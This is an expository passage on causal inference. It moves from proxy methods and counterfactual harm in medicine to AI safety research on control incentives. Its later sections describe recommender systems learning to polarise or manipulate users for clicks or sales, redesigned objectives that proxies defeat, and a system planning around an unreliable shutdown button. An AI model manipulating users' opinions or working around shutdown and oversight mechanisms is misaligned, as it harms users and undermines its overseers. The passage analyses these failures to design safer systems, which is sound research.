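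Song and colleagues rejected chlamydia alone as W because its link to region was too weak (p = 0.068). All five versions use the same two proxies, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. If region affected risk in some other way, such as by making preventive pills easier to get, all five could be wrong. The conclusion that cabotegravir works is better supported, because even the lowest estimated rate for placebo is about seven times the rate in the injection group.

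Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues reanalysed records of 5,735 patients in intensive care, 2,184 of whom had a catheter threaded into the right side of the heart. Ordinary regression suggested that the procedure shortened survival over the first 30 days by 1.25 days on average. The proxy method gave a reduction of 1.80 days (standard error 0.43). They used measures of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood as Z, and blood acidity and the share of red blood cells in the blood as W.

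A simple procedure selected the measurements for Z and W according to how strongly each was related to the treatment and to survival. This is weak evidence that W is linked to Z only through the hidden cause. Carbon dioxide makes blood more acidic, so the measurements of carbon dioxide and blood acidity are probably directly linked. Relying on the estimate of 1.80 days therefore requires a medical justification for the choice of proxies as well as a small standard error.

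According to *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025), applied researchers still seldom use the method, although health records contain many possible proxies. Much recent theory addresses proxies that don't meet the conditions. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) and *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) consider sets of candidate proxies that include invalid ones. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) considers weak proxies and aims to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment, not just the average.

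### Untreated cities as proxies

Sometimes only one unit receives a treatment. If a single city bans smoking in bars, researchers can compare it with a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of cities without a ban. They choose the weights so that the combination closely matches the city in the years before the ban, then use it to estimate what would have happened in that city without the ban. The untreated cities' figures act as W because they reflect hidden influences, such as the state of the economy, that also affect the city with the ban.

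They are also noisy proxies, so choosing the weights by ordinary regression can fail, as *Theory for Identification and Inference with Synthetic Controls* explains. Suppose that, before the ban, spending in the city's bars followed a hidden economic trend exactly. Spending in one comparison city followed the same trend but also had random ups and downs, with a quarter of the trend's variance. Regression then gives the comparison city a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of 1. If the trend later rises by 10 and the ban has no effect, the synthetic control rises by only 8 on average, so the ban seems to have increased spending by 2.

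A second untreated city can serve as Z if its random fluctuations are unrelated to those of the first. The two untreated cities then move together only because of the trend. Researchers can divide the covariance between the city with the ban and the second untreated city by the covariance between the two untreated cities. This gives the correct weight of 1, and the apparent effect disappears. The proxy approach also allows synthetic controls that aren't simple weighted sums, and *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* reports 2026 work that extends it in this direction.

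A synthetic control can estimate what would have happened in one city without the ban because researchers can observe that city many times beforehand. They usually can't do the same for a patient, because the outcome of an illness, recovery or death, happens only once.

### One patient's other outcome

In the doctor's example, 60% of patients would recover with the drug and 40% without it. As with Ted's exposure to asbestos, these averages don't show what would have happened to any one patient, or how many patients the drug would save or harm. The drug might save 20% and harm nobody, or save 60% and harm 40%.

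The records narrow this range. A patient whom the drug would harm would die with it and recover without it, so in the records she must have either taken it and died or gone without it and recovered. Each of these groups contains 12.5% of the patients, so the drug could harm at most 25% and save at most 45%.

Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that such information about individuals should influence decisions. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If the drug also relieves pain, everyone should be happy to take it in the first case, but Mueller and Pearl expect the second to scare away patients who can manage without the relief.

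The main example uses a trial and a survey of patients who were free to choose whether to take the drug. In the survey, 70% of women and 70% of men took it.

| Patients who survived | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| assigned the drug | 49% | 49% |
| assigned no drug | 21% | 21% |
| chose the drug | 27% | 70% |
| chose no drug | 70% | 70% |

The trial shows the same gain in survival, 28 percentage points, for both sexes. In the survey, any woman the drug would save either took it and survived or avoided it and died. These two groups make up 19% and 9% of women, so the drug saves at most 28%. Since the trial's gain equals the share saved minus the share harmed, the drug saves 28% of women and harms none.

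In the survey, 70% of men survived, although only 21% would have survived without the drug, so the drug must have saved at least 49% of men. Only 49% of men survive when assigned the drug, so it saves exactly that share, and no man would survive both with it and without it. The 21% who would survive without the drug would therefore die if they took it. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation but that men have a serious risk to consider.

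Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They would treat a patient whenever the average effect for people like him is positive. A man who knows nothing else about himself has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it. Learning that the 28-point gain comes from the drug saving 49% of men like him and harming 21% doesn't change either chance. The same reply applies to the drug that relieves pain. A patient who refuses it because it might kill her still has a 10% chance of dying, and she gives up the relief.

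The two sides recommend different treatments if a doctor gives extra weight to harm. Suppose he considers a death that the drug causes three times as bad as one that it could have prevented. For every 100 men, the drug saves 49 and kills 21. He withholds it because 49 is less than 3 × 21 = 63, and on average 79 of the men die instead of 51. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general objection that when the outcome is death, more people will usually die under a counterfactual policy.

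Someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one could accept those deaths. That view affects what a doctor has to estimate, though statistics can't settle whether it is right. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers rules that assign a loss to every combination of a patient's potential outcomes. Data identify the expected loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. An extra penalty for killing someone who would otherwise have lived depends on two outcomes together, so a trial alone generally can't determine the expected loss. Researchers are still working on the basis for such preferences, for example in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026).

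The dispute also depends on which information each side uses. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) objects that Mueller and Pearl use the survey only in their counterfactual analysis. It proves that, under their own minimal assumptions, an analysis based on interventions always agrees with the counterfactual one about harm if both use the same data.

The subtraction from the gambler's case gives survival rates for patients grouped by what they are inclined to choose. Men who would choose the drug survive 70% of the time with it and never without it, and the reverse is true of men who would avoid it. A doctor who only wants to save lives should therefore let men follow their inclination, which saves 70% of them. The drug improves women's survival whatever their inclination, so all women should take it. Neither recommendation requires knowing both potential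 outcomes of a single patient.

Mueller and Pearl can still argue that finding a large harmed group gives researchers a reason to look for a marker that identifies its members. Dawid and Senn's rule could then use the marker like any other measured characteristic. The two sides still disagree about a man with no marker and no clear inclination, for whom the drug raises the chance of survival but might also kill him.

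There may not even be a fact about whether such a man would have survived without the drug. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study outcomes that remain a matter of chance after every cause is fixed. In the doctor's example, suppose frailty is the only hidden cause and chance decides the rest. A sturdy patient recovers with probability 0.9 on the drug and 0.7 without it, so the probability that the drug would save her is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. It is also 0.27 for a frail patient, whose chances are 0.3 and 0.1. In the alternative version, where the grip test is more reliable, the same calculation gives 0.20. The drug's average effect is 0.20 in both versions, so even with this simple account of chance, the doctor can't use the average effect to work out how many people the drug saves.

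Watson and Beckers prove that allowing for chance doesn't by itself change the range of possible answers, so Mueller and Pearl's figures of 49% and 21% still hold. Additional assumptions can narrow the range in other cases. One such assumption is that no hidden condition makes survival certain or impossible. The men's figures contradict it, because men who choose the drug would have no chance of surviving without the drug.

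## The juror and the recommender, where proxies survive the cut

Proxies were useful in the doctor's records because they carried information about frailty. They get in the way when someone has to reason as if a fact were false, because other things she knows still carry information about that fact. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a juror in a murder trial. While testifying, a journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. The juror is almost certain that the report is true. She also thinks that anyone who joined the brawl is of bad character and that, given the other evidence, a man of bad character is almost certainly guilty.

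### Four ways to disregard a report

Armstrong considers four ways to obey the judge. One is for the juror to treat the instruction as an intervention, setting the brawl to "didn't happen" and cutting it from its causes. But she has heard the report, which is an effect of the brawl, so she now has to explain why a journalist would describe a brawl that the accused wasn't in. The explanation could be a conspiracy to frame him.

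Suppose the juror would have put the probability of the accused's guilt at 60% without the report. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that conspirators are framing an innocent man, in which case the journalist would certainly make the report. Otherwise, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the journalist would make it by mistake. Once she rules out the brawl, conspiracy and mistake are about equally likely, so the probability of guilt falls to about 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The judge wanted her to ignore the report, but she has counted it in the accused's favour.

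Pearl's three steps for a full counterfactual would avoid the conspiracy, because the journalist has nothing to report in the recomputed world without the brawl. But the juror would keep whatever the brawl had taught her about its causes. If a violent temper led the accused to join in, she would still believe he has one, which is the kind of inference the judge wants to exclude.

Alternatively, she could condition on the brawl not having happened, without cutting anything. She would still have to explain the report, and also any evidence about the brawl's causes. Suppose that the accused has a gang tattoo, and that the jury knows every member of the gang was in the brawl. If he wasn't in it, he isn't a member, and she needs another explanation for the tattoo. Armstrong suggests a mad tattooist who tattoos people in their sleep. A juror who believes in the tattooist may well doubt the rest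 of the case too.

If she intervenes instead, the tattoo's effect depends on the direction of one arrow. Suppose that he fought because he belonged to the gang:

tattoo ← gang membership → brawl

Cutting the arrow into the brawl leaves his membership to explain the tattoo. The juror then believes that he is a member, that all members fought and that he didn't fight, which can't all be true. Now suppose that the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony:

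brawl → gang membership → tattoo

The cut removes neither of these arrows. Without the brawl he wouldn't have become a member, so she needs the mad tattooist again.

Armstrong thinks this is a general problem, because most laws of physics work in both directions of time and people can often draw an arrow either way. In this case, a witness could settle whether the man joined the gang before or after the brawl, but the meaning of the judge's instruction shouldn't depend on the answer.

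The third option is to move to the closest world in which the accused wasn't in the brawl, even if that world contradicts what the juror has seen. In that world, the journalist says nothing about a brawl, the accused has no tattoo, and everything else is the same. This option needs a measure of how close two worlds are, and Lewis's measure wouldn't give this result. His closest worlds match ours until shortly before the brawl, so if the accused already had the tattoo, he would still have it.

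Changing a few observations is harder if the juror is an old friend of the accused who watched him plan the brawl for days and has videos of it. She would have to deny a large part of her experience. Armstrong compares her to a palaeontologist who has to suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago instead of 66 million. Most people can suppose this easily, but it contradicts much of what the palaeontologist knows.

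His fourth reading is therefore to reason from the closest model that lacks the expert knowledge, so the friend would judge the case as an ordinary juror would judge an ordinary defendant. Which model is closest depends on the purpose of the supposition. If the point of the supposition about dinosaurs is that a television commentator gave the wrong date, the palaeontologist can suppose that the commentator is well informed and ignore the fossils. If the point is that scientists have hidden the true date, she should think about the conspiracy as an outsider would.

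The fourth reading fits the trial best because the judge wants a verdict that doesn't use certain information, rather than an account of what would have happened without the brawl. Removing information from a juror's reasoning differs from changing an event in the world, and it requires removing the tattoo and the videos as well as the report.

### A recommender that ignores changed opinions

Engineers face a similar problem when they want a machine to choose as if it couldn't change people's minds. Suppose that a social media company trains a system to choose posts that get as many clicks as possible. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, model it with a graph that includes the path

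posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The user's original opinions also affect her influenced opinions, and the system has a model of the original ones to help it choose what to show her. The worry, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that the system will make users more predictable so that it can show them things they are sure to click on.

There is a *control incentive* on a variable if, for every best policy, the system's expected score would change when the variable took the value it would have had under some other decision and everything else stayed as it is under that policy. Carey and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to the score. The path above therefore allows an incentive to control opinions.

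We can calculate the incentive in an example from a commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). The system picks five posts to suggest in turn, and the user leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5 and on a post about pandas with probability 0.4. But if she reads a panda post, she becomes so interested in pandas that she clicks on every later one.

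| Five posts about | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her opinions never changed |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises clicks would choose panda posts. If the user's opinions were what they would have been after cat posts, the panda posts would get only 0.66 clicks instead of 2, so there is a control incentive on her opinions.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) analyses this problem with similar graphs. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the paper's simulation used a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. The algorithm learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that its later ones, which catered to the polarised users, would succeed more consistently.

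Carey and colleagues propose changing the score. Instead of actual clicks, the system gets credit for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's *original* opinions:

original opinions → predicted clicks ← posts → influenced opinions

The posts still influence opinions, but the influenced opinions no longer affect the score. In the panda example, the system now compares the figures in the last column and shows cats. This design cuts the link between one of the act's effects and the score, rather than the link between the act and its causes, as CDT does.

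The new design gets about half as many clicks, which a company might not accept. It also leaves the system indifferent to changes in people's opinions, so it gives no protection if every available post changes them. The commenter gives the example of a stock of stupid, viral posts, which could change opinions in a vicious cycle whichever ones the system chose.

The prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it alone. The commenter doubts that this is practical. Using only one post per user discards most of the data, and the assumption that posts don't affect each other is false. Pooling many users' records also makes it hard to separate people's original opinions from those they picked up on the site. *Discovering Agents* (2022)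 makes the related point that a redesigned recommender can still influence users in a goal-directed way if it learns its user model from past clicks.

### The longsword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman describe a problem that remains even if the company knows each user's original opinions exactly. In their example, a mobile game that sells weapons matches a new player against a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon, and they cite a patent for this kind of matching. The player loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys one. To stop this, the designers score the system on what the player would have spent if she had kept her original ranking of the weapons, *everything else being equal*.

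But a match can also teach the player how to use a weapon. Let K be the skill she has after the match and R her ranking of the weapons, which was originally R₀. If the opponent affects her spending only through K and R, the redesigned score for an opponent is

Σ P(K | opponent) × E(spending | K, R = R₀)

where the sum runs over the possible skills. To calculate it, the system needs to know what players with each skill spend when their ranking hasn't changed.

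In one version of the game, this is easy. The opponent has either a longsword or a flashy sword that is no better but costs more. Either match teaches the player to use a sword, but only the one against the flashy sword changes her ranking. The system needs to predict what someone with sword skills and the original ranking would buy. Players who have faced the longsword are all in that position, and they buy the cheaper longsword, so the flashy opponent gets no extra credit.

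Suppose the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, and is also no better than the longsword. Losing to it raises the player's opinion of maces and starts to teach her how to use one. The longsword costs $5 and the mace $20. Spending depends on ranking in one model of the data and on skill in another.

| Skill | Ranking | Does it occur? | Spending if ranking decides | Spending if skill decides |
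|---|---|---|---|---|
| sword | original | yes, after facing the longsword | $5 | $5 |
| mace | mace on top | yes, after facing the mace | $20 | $20 |
| mace | original | no | $5 | $20 |
| sword | mace on top | no | $20 | $5 |

Both models fit every purchase the system will ever see, but they give different predictions for the third row, which the redesigned score depends on. If the system learns the ranking model, it predicts $5 from either opponent and has no reason to favor the mace. If it learns the skill model, it predicts $20 from the mace, so it keeps matching players with mace-wielding opponents after the redesign. Removing the changed ranking from the calculation makes no difference in the skill model, because skill is a proxy for ranking and still carries the same information.

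The data lack overlap, and more players wouldn't help, since each new one would fall into one of the first two rows. The records of ordinary play in the casino had a similar gap, which the gambler could fill by switching machines. The game company could try teaching some players to use a mace without making them lose to one. But Armstrong and Gorman point out that skill and ranking both partly consist of the player's judgements about swords and maces, so it may not be possible to change one without changing the other.

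A few exceptions can make matters worse. Suppose 10 in 10,000 players who face the mace keep their original ranking. Six of them are artists who buy the mace for its looks, and four buy the longsword. Average spending in the third row is then (6 × 20 + 4 × 5) / 10 = $14, so the system would still match everyone against the mace because of what six artists bought.

The skill model might also be right. A player who has learned to use a mace has a sensible reason to buy one, even if she knows it is no better than a sword. The redesigned system would then be working as intended, although it would still sell the same expensive weapon. The commenter complains that the example doesn't make clear whether the harm is that the company maximises purchases or that it changes how players rank weapons. The design is only supposed to remove the incentive to change those rankings.

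### An incentive or a side effect

Carey and colleagues had already warned that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it. In their reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the recommender's designers agreed that the system might still influence opinions as a side effect of pursuing its real objective. They said that a control incentive covers only what the system has reason to use as a means. Everitt and colleagues renamed it an *instrumental control incentive* to make this clearer.

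Armstrong answered that the problem is "more dangerous than that", because a system can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. An ordinary side effect may be good or bad for the user and has no particular tendency to raise profits. In the mace example, the system picks the same opponents as one that is trying to change rankings, because changing rankings used to make money. The designers accepted that there might be subtleties here.

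The objection does not refute the theorem. No path runs through ranking to the predicted score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on ranking. But if the system has learned the skill model, there is a path from the choice of opponent through skill to the score, so an incentive to control skill is possible under the theorem. The designers could not see this possibility in their graph because it omitted skill.

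The commenter therefore redraws the graph with skill as a separate variable that influences ranking, and holds both at their original values. The system then doesn't need the missing row of the table. But it can still profit in other ways. For example, it might pick an opponent who is sure to steal all the player's possessions, so that she has to buy replacements. The designers could hold her possessions fixed too, but each such step leaves the system less able to do anything useful. The commenter thinks choosing opponents at random would be less cumbersome.

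*Discovering Agents* describes a test of a system's aims that doesn't rely on anyone's graph of them. Researchers change how a variable responds to its causes, let the system adapt, and see whether its policy changes. They then repeat the test with the variable cut off from its effects. The system values the variable for its own sake if the policy still responds, and only as a means if it doesn't.

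The test could expose the skill model in the game. Suppose the designers change the game so that losing to a mace no longer affects anyone's ranking. Players with mace skills and their original ranking would start to appear in the data. If ranking is what drives spending, these players would spend $5, and the system would learn this and stop preferring the mace. This change in policy would show that it had been benefiting from changed rankings, even though ranking had no path to its score. But the test only works if the designers can control how players form opinions, which is easier in a simulation than among real customers.

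### Using a random event

Armstrong and Gorman suggest defining the counterfactual over a random event that the system can't influence. The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015). One of his examples is an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. A random process may erase the oracle's answer before anyone reads it.

Suppose the oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail. A published forecast of failure could start a run on the bank and so cause the failure. To prevent this, the designers erase one forecast in a hundred at random, and train the oracle to be accurate in those cases. A forecast that nobody reads can't start a run, so training doesn't reward the oracle for causing one. Because the erasure is random, none of the oracle's inputs can act as a proxy for it. Random erasure also guarantees overlap, as in Dynomight's randomised market.

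Armstrong was willing to make the counterfactual case extremely rare. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system which reasons from very unlikely events may form strange beliefs, such as that its whole picture of the world is wrong. Its behaviour would also depend on what people do in those cases. He imagines a button that sets off explosives to stop an AI system and works 99.9999% of the time, while the system plans as if the explosives will never go off. If they did fail, the operators would probably panic and switch the machine off anyway, so the system would plan for that. Christiano sees no such difficulty with events that are reasonably likely, but making erasure that likely would mean losing more of the oracle's forecasts that someone could have used.

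Nate Soares objected that the method amounts to CDT. If an agent in Newcomb's problem assumes that a random event has made the predictor unreliable, it will take both boxes. Armstrong replied that he didn't intend the method for an agent's own decision, only for other events that could have turned out differently.

The method doesn't fill the third row of the weapons table, because no random event determines a player's ranking without affecting her skill. The company could let one player in a hundred shop before her match and score the system only on those purchases. These players still have their original skill and ranking, so no combination is missing. But the match can't affect what they have already bought, so the system's score would again be the same whichever opponent it chose.

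### Leaving out one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the redesigned recommender. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to program a machine with a ranking of those beliefs. An asset's price is another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

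Their system maximises only the effect of its acts that doesn't pass through the delicate part. Let Z(ā) be the state that the delicate part would be in after some default act ā. Then the objective for an act a is the expected value of

U(a, Z(ā))

This is the score for action a if the delicate part develops as it would have after ā. The designers can calculate Z(ā) by simulating a policy they trust, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or freezing the delicate part at its present value, as when the recommender is scored on original opinions.

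They illustrate the objective with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary system pushes him in and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and freeze it, the short route appears blocked whatever the robot does, so the robot takes the long one.

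A simple penalty for pushing would work as well here, but it requires the designers to know in advance what to penalise. The path-specific robot also adapts to accidents. If it sometimes acts at random and happens to push the person in, it then takes the short route, because he is no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this behaviour, but by the same logic the robot has no reason to pull him out.

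The approach is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that acts not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under pressure in the right places but survives careless handling. They relate this condition to Armstrong and Gorman's problem, in which the posts a person finds most interesting, given her current views, also happen to radicalise her. A recommender that predicts her original preferences perfectly will still show her those posts. Better overlap wouldn't prevent this failure, because it doesn't come from a lack of data.

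Their simulation shows a milder case. A group of neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. From time to time, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst-scoring ones. Path-specific scoring made preferences drift more slowly than ordinary scoring did, with little loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the networks recommended articles at random. More accurate recommendations also caused more drift, because users saw their favourite topics more often.

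The researchers wrote the simulation's rules for preferences and clicks, so they could calculate what users with their original preferences would have clicked on. A real company would have to estimate this from data, and the simulation doesn't test whether a system can learn the right counterfactual that way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't measure path-specific effects without further assumptions. For example, a user's loyalty to the site might affect both how much she clicks and how her opinions develop. The objective would need her loyalty to have one value for its effect on clicks and another for its effect on her opinions, and no user can have both. Even within a single step, the mace example would need a combination of skill and ranking that never occurs.

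*MONA* (2025) applies the same theorem to a method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that avoids this difficulty by cutting more paths. An ordinary system that learns from rewards over many steps has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, each act earns only its immediate reward and a score for approval, so the system has an incentive to control the next state but no later ones. If the recommender got credit for one post at a time, it would compare 0.5 with 0.4 and choose cats. It could do this using users' actual clicks, without predicting what someone with unchanged opinions would have clicked on.

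The approval score is meant to account for later consequences that the immediate reward leaves out, but it could bring the problem back if the company based its approval on which posts had led to the most clicks in the past, since panda posts would then score well. MONA also wouldn't help if the player bought her weapon immediately after the match. Her changed ranking would be part of the state that follows the system's choice, so the incentive to control it would remain.
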